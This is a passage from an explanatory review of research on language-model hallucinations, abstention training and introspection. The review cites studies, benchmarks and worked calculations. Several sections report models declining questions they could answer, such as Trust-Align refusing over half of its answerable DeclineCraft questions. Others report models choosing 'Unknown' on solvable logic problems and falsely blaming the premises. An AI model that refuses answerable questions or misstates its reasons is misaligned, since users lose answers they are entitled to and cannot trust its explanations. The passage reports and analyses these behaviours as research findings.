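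The same researchers tested whether abstention training can do better than the probes. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with one of ten ways of declining, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. They then tested it on new questions, 200 for each type of original answer. The model declined 82% of the questions it had originally answered with unassociated errors, 28% of those it had answered with associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Because it was no more likely to decline where it had made an associated error than where it had been right, the 28% is no evidence that it had learned to recognise any of those errors.

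This model's abstention training included no associated errors, so the researchers trained another copy on 1,000 of them instead. That copy declined only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Their explanation is that the hidden states of associated errors differ from person to person, so the model finds no shared pattern to apply to people outside the training set.

A worked example applies the rates of the model trained on unassociated errors to all of Llama's original answers, to show how such training would change the errors users see.

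| | Before training | Share declined | Still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 29.5% | about 2,470 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 28% | about 1,010 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 82% | about 1,330 |

The training would remove almost three quarters of the errors and raise the share of the model's answers that are correct from 29% to 51%. The model would also lose about 1,030 of its 3,506 correct answers. Associated errors, which probes and probabilities fail to detect, would make up about 43% of the remaining errors, up from 16% before the training.

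These figures are extrapolated from small test sets. With 200 questions of each kind, sampling error alone means the true share could be from about 36% to 51%. The mix of questions is also artificial, since 60% led to unassociated errors. People probably ask more about well-known subjects than obscure ones. If the same rates held for the most popular people in the dataset, associated errors would rise from 29% to about 62% of the errors about them.

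### Errors the model holds with high confidence

Sorting errors by attention leaves out how confident the model was. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by confidence alone. It calls a wrong answer a "delusion", a term from psychiatry, if the model is more confident in it than it is, on average, in its correct answers to the same dataset. If the model's confidence in its correct answers averages 0.90, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.93 is a delusion, and one with 0.85 is an ordinary hallucination.

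Confidence was measured in five ways. Token probability is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. For P(True), the model judges whether its own answer is true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to "True". The other two measures are percentages stated by the model, one given with the answer and the other when asked afterwards. The table shows the share of each model's TriviaQA errors that counted as delusions.

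| Model | Token probability | Agreement | P(True) | Stated with answer | Stated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 17% | 43% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 32% | 49% | 78% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 20% | 35% | 62% | 69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32% | 53% | 78% | 39% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23% | 42% | 72% | 30% | 28% |

Depending on the measure, delusions can thus make up a fifth of the same model's errors or more than two thirds. The highest figures probably reflect the measure more than the model. If a small model states 95% confidence for nearly every answer, a few lower figures can pull the average for its correct answers just below 95%, and almost every error then counts as a delusion. When Xu and colleagues averaged token probability, agreement and P(True), the share fell to 17% for Llama-3.1-8B and 34% for Qwen2.5-72B. These estimates are more believable,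 but they still depend on a threshold set by each model's own correct answers.

Delusions were harder to remove than other errors. When the instructions allowed Llama-3.1-8B to say "I don't know", it declined 4% of the questions that had produced delusions and 19% of those that had produced other errors. The most demanding instructions raised these figures to 40% and 70%. Models also kept delusions more often than other errors when the researchers showed them their earlier answers and asked them to reconsider.

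The researchers then used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to train the models to abstain, replacing wrong answers with "I don't know" much as R-Tuning does. They varied the share of these replacements in the training set. When it was half, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 73% of delusions and 91% of other errors on new TriviaQA questions. The rates were 70% and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 82% and 89% for Mistral-7B.

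The 73% rate is not enough to show that abstention training reaches most delusions, because Llama also declined 57% of all the test questions, although it had originally answered only 29% of them wrongly. If the delusions are those that token probability identifies, the published rates imply that it declined more than 40% of the questions it had previously got right. When replacements made up only a tenth of the training set, it declined 22% of delusions, 44% of other errors and, by the same calculation, no more than 8% of the questions it had got right. So on questions similar to the training set, the model learned to treat delusions somewhat differently from correct answers, which is more than Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors.

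The difference disappears on Natural Questions, which was not part of the training. The model trained with a tenth of replacements declined 70% of ordinary errors there but only 45% of delusions. The published figures imply that it also declined between 41% and 46% of the questions it had originally got right. The training carried over to uncertain errors on new questions, but apparently not to confident ones.

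Outside evidence can reduce delusions almost as much as it reduces other errors. Giving Llama-3.1-8B twenty retrieved passages with each TriviaQA question cut its delusions by 65% and its other errors by 68%. The difficulty seems to be lowering the model's confidence in its delusions without such evidence.

Xu and colleagues also studied how delusions form. They fine-tuned a model on questions about made-up entities, so that it could not rely on earlier knowledge, and mixed in wrong answers. Delusions increased faster when the wrong answers repeated the same mistake than when they varied. Some delusions formed even when every training answer was correct. For each of these, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions with that same answer. After the researchers removed the most similar examples and retrained the model, errors fell from 6.8% to 3.8% of answers, and delusions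 fell from 9.9% to 3.8% of errors. A model can apparently become confident of a false answer by learning it as the true answer to a similar question. That would also explain why "Sydney" and "Chicago" are tempting mistakes.

### Whether these errors are cases of double ignorance

A model is doubly ignorant only if it lacks the right answer and has no internal evidence against its wrong one. Neither way of sorting errors tests for both conditions.

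Associated errors may include many cases where the model has the right answer. Cheang and colleagues recorded one answer to one wording of each question, so a slip such as "Arctic fox" for Greenland's national animal would count the same as missing knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares some such failures to a word on the tip of one's tongue. The model has stored the fact and can recognise it among several options, but does not recall it when asked the question. Reasoning before answering can help the model recall it.

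High-confidence errors show a similar mixture. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95, and measured how highly the model ranked the first token of the right answer when it chose the wrong one. On TriviaQA, where most subjects are well known, the median rank was 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for a Qwen model. On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the median ranks were 42 and 16. A high rank for one token is weak evidence of knowledge, since many names begin with the same token. Still, the results suggest that a model is more likely to lack the answer altogether on obscure subjects, which makes those errors better candidates for double ignorance.

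Confident errors and associated errors also tend to involve different subjects. On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects of middling to low popularity, while associated errors cluster on the most popular ones. A model can thus be highly confident in an answer about someone who rarely appears in its training data. Neither category can therefore serve as a proxy for the other, although Cheang and colleagues found that the model's probabilities tend to be concentrated in associated errors too.

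Much of this confidence comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Huang and colleagues compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-trained versions on 22,267 questions. Each base model made between 38 and 104 errors at or above the 0.95 threshold, while the trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. In a further test on three pairs of models, the trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many without the chat format. This complicates abstention training, which often starts from an instruction-trained model, because some errors that the base model would have made with less confidence already look certain by then.

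The researchers attribute part of the increase to preference training, which keeps rewarding a wider gap in probability between the preferred and rejected replies, however wide the gap already is. When they capped the gap, Mistral-7B made up to 35% fewer confident errors than after equally long training without a cap.

However, a model can give an answer a high probability without being convinced of it. Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate 2,000 confident errors from 2,000 equally confident correct answers in versions of Mistral-7B. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82, while checking whether the model repeated its answer did little better than chance, at 0.52 to 0.54. These results suggest that the model's hidden states contain some sign of the errors, although Huang and colleagues write that confident errors give no early warning inside the model. Some of these errors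 therefore seem to be unsupported assertions rather than convictions.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) reports similar results on financial questions, but also gives a reason for caution. It examined answers that three models repeated in all eight further attempts. On one set of questions, the share of these unanimous answers that were wrong ranged from 15% for Llama-3.1-8B to 23% for Qwen3-8B, with Gemma-2-9B in between. Probes separated the wrong unanimous answers from the right ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best signal from the model's output. But in a pilot test on all answers, a probe on a copy of Qwen with random parameters still reached about 0.63, because some errors can be predicted from the text alone. The probes' AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang moved them from one set of financial questions to another. Each question came with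 a document containing the necessary figures, so most errors came from misreading or miscalculation rather than missing knowledge.

No study here counts the errors that meet every condition for double ignorance. Such an error would have to persist when the question is reworded, score high on several measures of confidence, and be undetectable by probes. Associated errors come closest to meeting the last condition, since probes barely detect them, while delusions come closest to meeting the confidence condition.

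### Choosing better training examples

The training may have failed because the examples were too few or badly chosen. Cheang and colleagues trained their model on only 2,000 examples, in a single pass. With more data, a model might learn a pattern that theirs missed, though in the delusions study, training on 10,000 examples did not teach a pattern that carried over to Natural Questions.

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) indirectly tests whether labelling confident errors helps. The researchers trained two versions of each of six models, which ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters. One version learned to say "I'm not sure" wherever the original model had been wrong. The other learned to say it wherever the original model had given its answer a low probability, whether or not the answer was right, and to repeat the original answer everywhere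 else. The first method therefore labels every confident error as a case for abstaining, while the second trains the model to repeat those errors.

If models could learn from the correctness labels, the version trained with them should have made fewer errors than the version trained without them. On 700 new questions, with both versions answering about equally often, the researchers found no detectable difference for any of the six models. Llama-3.1-8B originally got 44.5% of the questions wrong. After training, it was wrong on 14.9% of those it still answered with labels and 16.4% without them. This suggests that models trained on correctness labels mostly learn to abstain where their confidence is low. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each model only once per method, and a test of this size could have missed a small difference. They name confident errors as the main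 weakness of their method. By their count, 36% of all questions received wrong answers too confident for it to flag.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the hidden states to choose the training examples. They begin with the observation that marking answers as right or wrong mislabels lucky guesses and slips. They train a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model will answer correctly, and then compute how far each remaining question lies from the probe's dividing line:

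d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Here *x* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and constant, and ‖w‖ is the length of *w*. The probe's classification is uncertain for questions close to the line. The method discards the three quarters of questions nearest the line and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The target is "I don't know" for questions on the "unknown" side and the correct answer for those on the "known" side.

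The gains over R-Tuning were modest. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines how well a model answers with how well it abstains, Llama-3-8B scored 77.1 on TriviaQA, compared with 74.4 under R-Tuning, and 64.0 on Natural Questions, compared with 58.7. Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 on TriviaQA, compared with 75.0, and 61.6 on Natural Questions, compared with 58.7. Distance from the line seems to matter, because training Qwen on the nearest quarter instead of the farthest lowered its TriviaQA score to 73.2.

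An and colleagues do not report results for confident errors separately, and the design gives little reason to expect much improvement on them. If a wrong answer resembles correct recall, the probe will place the question on the "known" side, possibly far from the line, where the filter for doubtful examples will not remove it. The method then trains the model on the correct answer, which may teach it that one fact but does not teach it to abstain on similar errors.

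Familiar subjects also remained difficult in tests by An and colleagues. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 94.5% of questions about artificial entities but on only 67.6% of questions that contradict common sense about real things. They suggest that familiar subjects create an "illusion of knowledge".

Better examples might still help. Simhi and colleagues trained probes on errors that Llama-3.1-8B made despite knowing the answer, and found that a probe trained under one kind of prompt also worked well under others. These errors evidently share an internal pattern, at least within the same model and dataset. If some associated errors belong to this group, abstention training might reach them, although it would be better to get the model to give the right answer, which it already knows.

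### Evidence from larger models

All the models that these researchers trained to abstain had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers tested them on short factual questions. The leading systems of 2026 are far more capable, and many reason at length or search for information before they answer. The available evidence on larger models covers how often they make errors they are convinced of and how easy those errors are to detect, but not whether abstention training reaches them.

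*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and science questions. It called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed at about the same level or rose slightly. The delusions study found a similar pattern. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, errors on TriviaQA fell from 29% to 17% of all questions, while delusions measured by agreement rose from 6% to 9%. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen, such delusions fell from 13% to 10% of all questions, but their share of the errors grew.

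It is uncertain whether larger models carry a clearer sign of the errors they are convinced of. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe on written reasoning detected errors with an AUROC of 0.669 in a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.762 at 14 billion and 0.977 at 72 billion. But those scores combine all errors, and a probe can score high overall by detecting the hesitant ones.

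Tan and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their probes scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors but 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. Adding the hidden states of a different model that had read the same answer raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A second model can therefore help detect some of the errors that probes of the first model miss, much as Socrates could see the politician's ignorance when the politician could not.

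## Does abstention training suppress answers the model has?

Abstention training can also make a model withhold answers it would have got right. The model that Cheang and colleagues trained on unassociated errors declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Some loss is unavoidable, since any cautious rule withholds a few right answers. Comparing the answers a model withholds with those it still gives can help show whether it loses more than it has to.

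Suppose a model gets a share A of all questions right when it has to answer every one. After training it attempts only a share c of them. Let a be its accuracy on the questions it attempts and w the accuracy it would have had on the rest. If training leaves the answers themselves unchanged, then

A = c·a + (1 − c)·w

Random abstention leaves both a and w equal to A. Abstention that tracks ignorance raises a above A and lowers w below it, so the withheld answers would have to be wrong more often than the model's answers in general. It isn't enough for most of them to be wrong, because a model that gets 80% of a hard set wrong would withhold mostly wrong answers even if it abstained at random. Training may also change the answers, in which case the equation no longer holds and both a and w need measuring.

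### A case where abstention tracks ignorance

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to *TruthRL* and its three-way reward. They trained each of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, separately on three sets of factual questions, and tested it on new questions from the same set. When a trained model declined to answer a question, the original model had got it wrong 84% of the time on average. The published figures imply that the original models got about 55% of all questions wrong, so the trained models were much better than chance at selecting which questions to decline.

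To see where the improvement came from, the researchers split the error rate among the answers given, r, into parts:

r = r₀/c − G − D(1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate, and D is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. G is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, as a share of the answers given. They then compared *TruthRL* with a method that needs no abstention training. It withholds the original model's answers with the highest semantic entropy (the ones that vary most in meaning when the model answers repeatedly) until it has withheld as many as *TruthRL*. The table converts their results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA into counts per 1,000 questions.

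| | Original model | After *TruthRL* | Original model, least consistent answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld, originally wrong | 0 | 235 | 237 |
| Withheld, originally right | 0 | 38 | 36 |
| Wrong answers given | 398 | 118 | 161 |
| Right answers given | 602 | 609 | 566 |

In this case, training suppressed few correct answers. The trained model withheld about 6% of the answers the original had got right, and made up for them by answering other questions better. But it was no better at choosing what to withhold than the simple consistency check. The same holds across all nine combinations of model and question set, where D averaged 84.3% for *TruthRL* and 84.6% for semantic entropy. *TruthRL* had the lower error rate because it improved the answers.

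Zhang and colleagues therefore propose training a model only to answer correctly and leaving abstention to an outside check. Using a probe as the check gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than *TruthRL* and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning when the share of questions answered was equal. R-Tuning also had a higher error rate than the untrained model with its least consistent answers withheld (29.0% against 23.6%). Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence less useful for predicting its errors, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, but a new probe fitted after training still worked well.

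### Abstention outside the training setting

Trained models do much worse when the task differs from the one they trained on. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on the update history of the video game Minecraft. It uses 2,642 pages of a fan-written encyclopedia as they stood on 31 March 2025. Those pages answer 700 of its 1,000 questions. The other 300 are based on pages created later, which describe features added to the game since. Each question comes with five passages retrieved from the older pages, and a model can also use what it remembers from training. Neither source should contain the answers to the 300 newer questions.

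The benchmark counts an abstention as correct only if the model admits that it lacks the information. When the researchers asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Gemma 4 31B replied that its passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and so gave no protection. The item exists, but the older pages don't mention it. Thakur and colleagues call a reply like Qwen's a premise denial and count it as a failure even if the claim is true, because the model had no basis for it.

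Among the 27 main models the researchers tested, larger ones answered more accurately but were no better at admitting that they lacked an answer. The researchers also tested two models from the Trust-Align family, whose developers used preference training to make them abstain. The table compares each with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. The attempt rates of the Qwen models follow from the published accuracies.

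| | Qwen2.5-3B | Trust-Align 3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Trust-Align 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 35.7% | 89.3% | 57.0% | 89.7% |
| Share of answerable questions attempted | about 98% | 43.6% | about 96% | 42.7% |
| Accuracy on those attempted | 50.3% | 52.2% | 60.5% | 57.4% |
| Accuracy over all answerable questions | 49.1% | 22.7% | 57.9% | 24.5% |

Both models abstained correctly far more often, but they also declined more than half of the questions they could have answered from the passages or from memory. Accuracy on the questions they still attempted hardly changed. On the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, its starting model scored 43%, compared with 49% overall. On the 401 that the 7B model declined, its starting model scored 52%, compared with 58% overall. The declined questions were therefore only slightly harder than a random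 selection would have been.

Accuracy was unchanged because two effects offset each other. These figures imply that the starting models scored about 57% and 65% on the questions their trained versions attempted. The trained models therefore chose somewhat easier questions, but answered them less accurately than the starting models had, scoring 52% and 57%.

Trust-Align is trained to abstain whenever the retrieved documents lack the answer, even if the model could answer from memory. A model that follows this rule perfectly will therefore look too cautious on a benchmark that also accepts answers from memory. But the rule explains few of these abstentions. For 91% of answerable questions, the passage containing the answer was among the five retrieved, so at most 63 questions lacked it. Even if the 3B model declined all 63, it also declined at least 332 questions whose answers were in the retrieved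 passages.

An instruction can have a similar effect without any training. When the researchers told six ordinary models to answer only from a single retrieved passage, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When the instructions also let them use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. Many of the refusals under the single-passage instruction were justified, because the passage was the right one for less than half of the answerable questions.

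Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, did better. It abstained correctly on 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of answerable ones. Its accuracy on those attempts works out to about 61%, compared with 50% for the model it started from. But the starting model, when given Abstain-R1's own prompt, already abstained correctly on 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones, so most of the gain in abstention came from the prompt.

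Written reasoning had a different effect in the thirteen models in the study that can answer with or without it. When they had no passages to consult, turning reasoning on changed 372 abstentions into premise denials, but only 51 premise denials into abstentions. A model that had admitted it lacked the answer now claimed there was nothing to know, which is a step from recognising its ignorance towards wrongly thinking it knows.

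### What an "Unknown" option brings out

Whether a model abstains can also depend on how a question is presented. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic problems whose premises prove a conclusion true or false. They then repeated the problems with "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. The researchers call this "Abstention Inflation" and attribute it to the extra option rather than to real uncertainty.

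The main control replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the irrelevant word almost as often as "Unknown", with a difference of at most 6.2 percentage points for any model and problem set. This shows that the word itself hardly matters, but not that the models were certain of the answer. One model wrote that it could not determine the truth value from the premises, and then chose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". A person who was unsure and had no better option might do the same.

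Results on other questions also count against the idea that any extra option is enough. When the researchers added "Unknown" to four-option questions on science, medicine and general knowledge, accuracy barely changed. GPT-5.4-nano abstained far too rarely on one set of four-option reasoning questions, choosing "Unknown" on just 5.6% of them while getting only about half right.

The models chose which problems to answer better than the fall in overall accuracy suggests. Their accuracy on the problems they still answered, calculated from the published results, rose in every case.

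| Model and problem set | Right without the option | Chose "Unknown" | Right among remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 42.4% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 19.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 69.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 22.2% | 92.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 38.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 15.4% | 93.6% |

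To find out what the models had withheld, Ling and colleagues took the problems on which they had chosen "Unknown" and removed the option. The models then got about 66% right, which the researchers treat as evidence of bias rather than inability. With only two options, though, guessing gives 50%. If a share k of the answers was known and the models guessed the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66

so k = 0.32. About a third of the abstentions hid an answer the model could work out, and about two thirds may have reflected real uncertainty. The researchers make the same calculation in an appendix and call 32% a strict lower bound, but it depends on the guesses being no better than chance. If partial reasoning made them right 60% of the time, the known share would be only 15%. The models also chose "Unknown" more often on problems that needed more steps, and chose it 85% of the time when the premises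 really did leave the conclusion open.

In these problems, "Unknown" is also a claim that the premises don't settle the question either way. The models' explanations for abstaining cited the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. Those explanations were false because every problem had an answer. Some of the abstentions may therefore have been wrong answers about the premises, closer to a premise denial than to Socrates' admission that he did not know.

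To find where in the network the effect arises, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's final scoring step to the hidden state at each layer. In Olmo-3-7B, adding the option to answer "Unknown" raised that answer's score mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. The rise was largest in the version fine-tuned on example replies, smaller in the base model and very small in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers interpret this as a late override of a correct answer already present in the middle layers. They acknowledge that their evidence for the override is indirect, and they did not try to read "True" or "False" from the middle layers. Another model read the written reasoning behind the abstentions and found the right conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite one in 37.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

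A comparison of Google's Gemma 4 models before and after instruction tuning gives better evidence that training contributes. In the two smallest models, tuning raised both accuracy and needless abstention. On the FLD problems, abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points for each point of accuracy gained. Ling and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards abstention equally on impossible and merely difficult problems, so a small model learns to treat them alike. In the two largest models, the gap between tuned and base versions nearly closed, partly because the large base models chose "Unknown" more often than the small ones did, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

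### What a low hallucination rate can hide

Public rankings of models rarely report what a model withheld. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, publishes a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

H = W / (1 − C)

where C is the share of questions answered correctly and W the share answered wrongly. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. It means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half of the time and usually abstained otherwise.

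The rate varies widely among leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..."). In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...").

A program that replied "I do not know" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero. In an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis rankings, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably has few of the answers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% right. By the formula above, their hallucination rates are about 0.05% and 29%. Yet the second model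 might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. The rates therefore don't show which model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstained would score 0. When the benchmark launched (Artificial Analysis, 2025), the leading models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's models did well by making few errors, and OpenAI's and xAI's by answering more questions correctly. In the autumn of 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.

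The index and the rate together give a rough breakdown of each model's replies, assuming every reply was right, wrong or an abstention. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and abstained on 37%. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong, and abstained on 17%. Gemini was therefore right on about 93% of the questions it attempted and Claude on about 79%. Gemini may be better at recognising its likely errors, or it may just require more confidence before it answers. Deciding between these explanations would require ranking Claude's answers by confidence, keeping only the most confident ones, as many as Gemini gave, and comparing the error rates.

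### Losing abstention without gaining knowledge

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAT* that teaching a model new facts makes a very large difference to how it handles unrelated questions it still can't answer. This would not be expected if abstention depended directly on what a model knows. They took two models that abstained when asked about things they could not know, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and fine-tuned each on one of three sets of new facts, two invented and one drawn from news reports. They then asked each model unrelated questions with no verifiable answer.

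After ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters, human judges found that neither model ever acknowledged its ignorance, whichever set of facts it had learned. For example, the researchers asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025, a date after its training data ended. Before fine-tuning, it replied that it had no information about such an announcement. After learning a set of invented facts, it named a 14-year-old boy. The correct answer is Pope Francis. A method that trains only a few added parameters preserved abstention on at most 15% of the questions, and R-Tuning on at most 19%.

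The models still didn't know the answers to these questions, but they responded differently. Their hidden states changed too. Before fine-tuning, Llama's final-layer states for familiar facts were clearly separate from those for invented subjects. Afterwards, in the projection examined, the states for invented subjects it had never seen overlapped with those for facts it knew. Fine-tuning on new facts can apparently damage both the internal signal that a model doesn't know something and its habit of acting on that signal.

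The loss is preventable. Shen and colleagues froze most of the parameters during fine-tuning. For each new fact, they also replaced the subject's name with an invented one and penalised the model if its response to the altered question differed from its response before fine-tuning. The models learned the new facts almost perfectly and still abstained on 95% to 100% of the unanswerable questions. Mixing questions the model could not answer into the training data helped less, preserving abstention on 49% to 81%.

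Changing a small share of a model's fine-tuning examples can also change how often it abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the 2.5% of examples they estimated to affect abstention most and rewrote only the replies. Replies that declined to answer made four models abstain more on unanswerable questions, and replies that encouraged answering made them abstain less. The gains were largest on the targeted kinds of unanswerable question, so the models had not simply become more reluctant to answer questions in general.

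### When lost answers are a fair price

Defenders of abstention training can reply that losing some answers is acceptable where errors do serious harm. Shen and colleagues describe abstention as a critical safeguard in fields such as medicine and law. A doctor can look up a dose that a system declines to give, but she may not notice that a confident answer is wrong. Whether this defence succeeds depends on how much harm an error would do and on which answers the model withholds.

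If a right answer earns one point and an error loses c points, withholding a group of answers raises the expected score when their accuracy is below c/(1 + c). Accuracy was 66% on the logic problems where models chose "Unknown", so withholding those answers helps once the penalty for an error exceeds about two points. The answers the models still gave were right 91% of the time, so they remain worth giving until the penalty reaches about ten points. Between these two penalties, the abstentions that Ling and colleagues criticise are a reasonable policy on the whole, even though they hide some answers the models could have worked out.

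For the Trust-Align models the defence is much weaker. On all 1,000 DeclineCraft questions, the published rates imply about 159 right answers and 178 errors for the 3B version, counting premise denials as errors. Its starting model gave 344 right answers and made 532 errors. The 3B version scores higher than its starting model when the penalty for an error is above about 0.5 points. But above about 0.9 points its score is negative, so a program that always abstained would beat it. The 7B version beats both its starting model and constant abstention only when the penalty is between about 1.0 and 1.1 points. So in high-stakes uses, these models still answer too many questions that they get wrong.

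Different uses also call for different amounts of caution, and abstention training makes the amount hard to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained models with *TruthRL* using abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. If a developer uses a separate confidence check instead, they can change the threshold without retraining, and the system still has the answers it withheld.

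## What does a model draw on when it says it does not know?

A developer can check a model's answers externally, but a user in a chat usually has only the model's own report that it does not know. How far to trust that report depends on what produces it. The model's stated reasons are not enough to show this, since the models that chose "Unknown" on solvable logic problems mostly attributed that answer to a fault in the problem.

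### Three sources of the same sentence

Suppose the user asks again for the birth year of the minor poet, and the model replies that it does not know. It may be responding to cues in the question, such as the rare name and the obscure date. Anyone who read the question could guess from these cues that a language model would fail, without knowing anything about this particular model.

The reply may instead depend on the model's internal state. The model may retrieve no year, or spread its probabilities over several, and either may make "I do not know" more likely. The model has introspective access only in this case, meaning that its report about its own state comes from that state and not from evidence open to any observer.

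The model may also draw on what it has learned about the abilities of AI systems. Its training text contains a lot about earlier language models, including their tendency to invent dates. A model could decline to answer because text about AI makes that the expected reply, regardless of what it has learned about the poet.

All three sources usually lead to the same reply. They diverge when a model happens to know an obscure poet well, lacks a fact about a famous one, or is much more capable than the systems its training text describes. The first two sources also overlap, because the familiarity features that lead a model to decline are part of its internal state but largely reflect how common a name is, which an observer could estimate too.

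### A test for introspective access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) borrows the idea of privileged access from the philosophy of mind. A hungry person knows she is hungry in a way that others do not, since they have to go by her face, her words or a measurement. The paper also describes a language model that only seemed to have such access. After writing a sentence, the model could correctly report its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens. But a different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same prompt and sentence, so the correct report was not evidence of privileged access.

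The standard test compares two models. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains, researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour and train a second to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. Both can learn the patterns in the data, but if the first model also has access to its own state, it should predict better. To apply the test to ignorance, researchers have both models predict whether the first will answer a question correctly.

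In an invented example, model A answers 10,000 questions, and researchers train both A and another model, B, on the record of which answers were right. Each then predicts A's success on 2,000 new questions. If both are right 80% of the time, A seems to predict its own success fairly well, but the result gives no reason to think that it used information unavailable to B. If A scores 80% and B only 74%, A may have used such information, or B may be worse at predicting. To find out which, the researchers repeat the test with B's answers.

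| Predicting A's success: A / B | Predicting B's success: A / B | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 78% / 78% | No sign of access |
| 80% / 74% | 82% / 76% | A is the better predictor of both models |
| 80% / 74% | 72% / 78% | Each model predicts itself best, which is evidence of access |

### Models that predict their own behaviour

In psychology, metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers do not agree on how to define it for language models or on whether the models have it.

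*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an influential early study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, reported fairly positive results from training models to estimate, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. According to *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026), this worked better with a small probe added to the model than with training the model to write its estimate as text. But good estimates can come from cues in the question as well as from access to the model's own knowledge.

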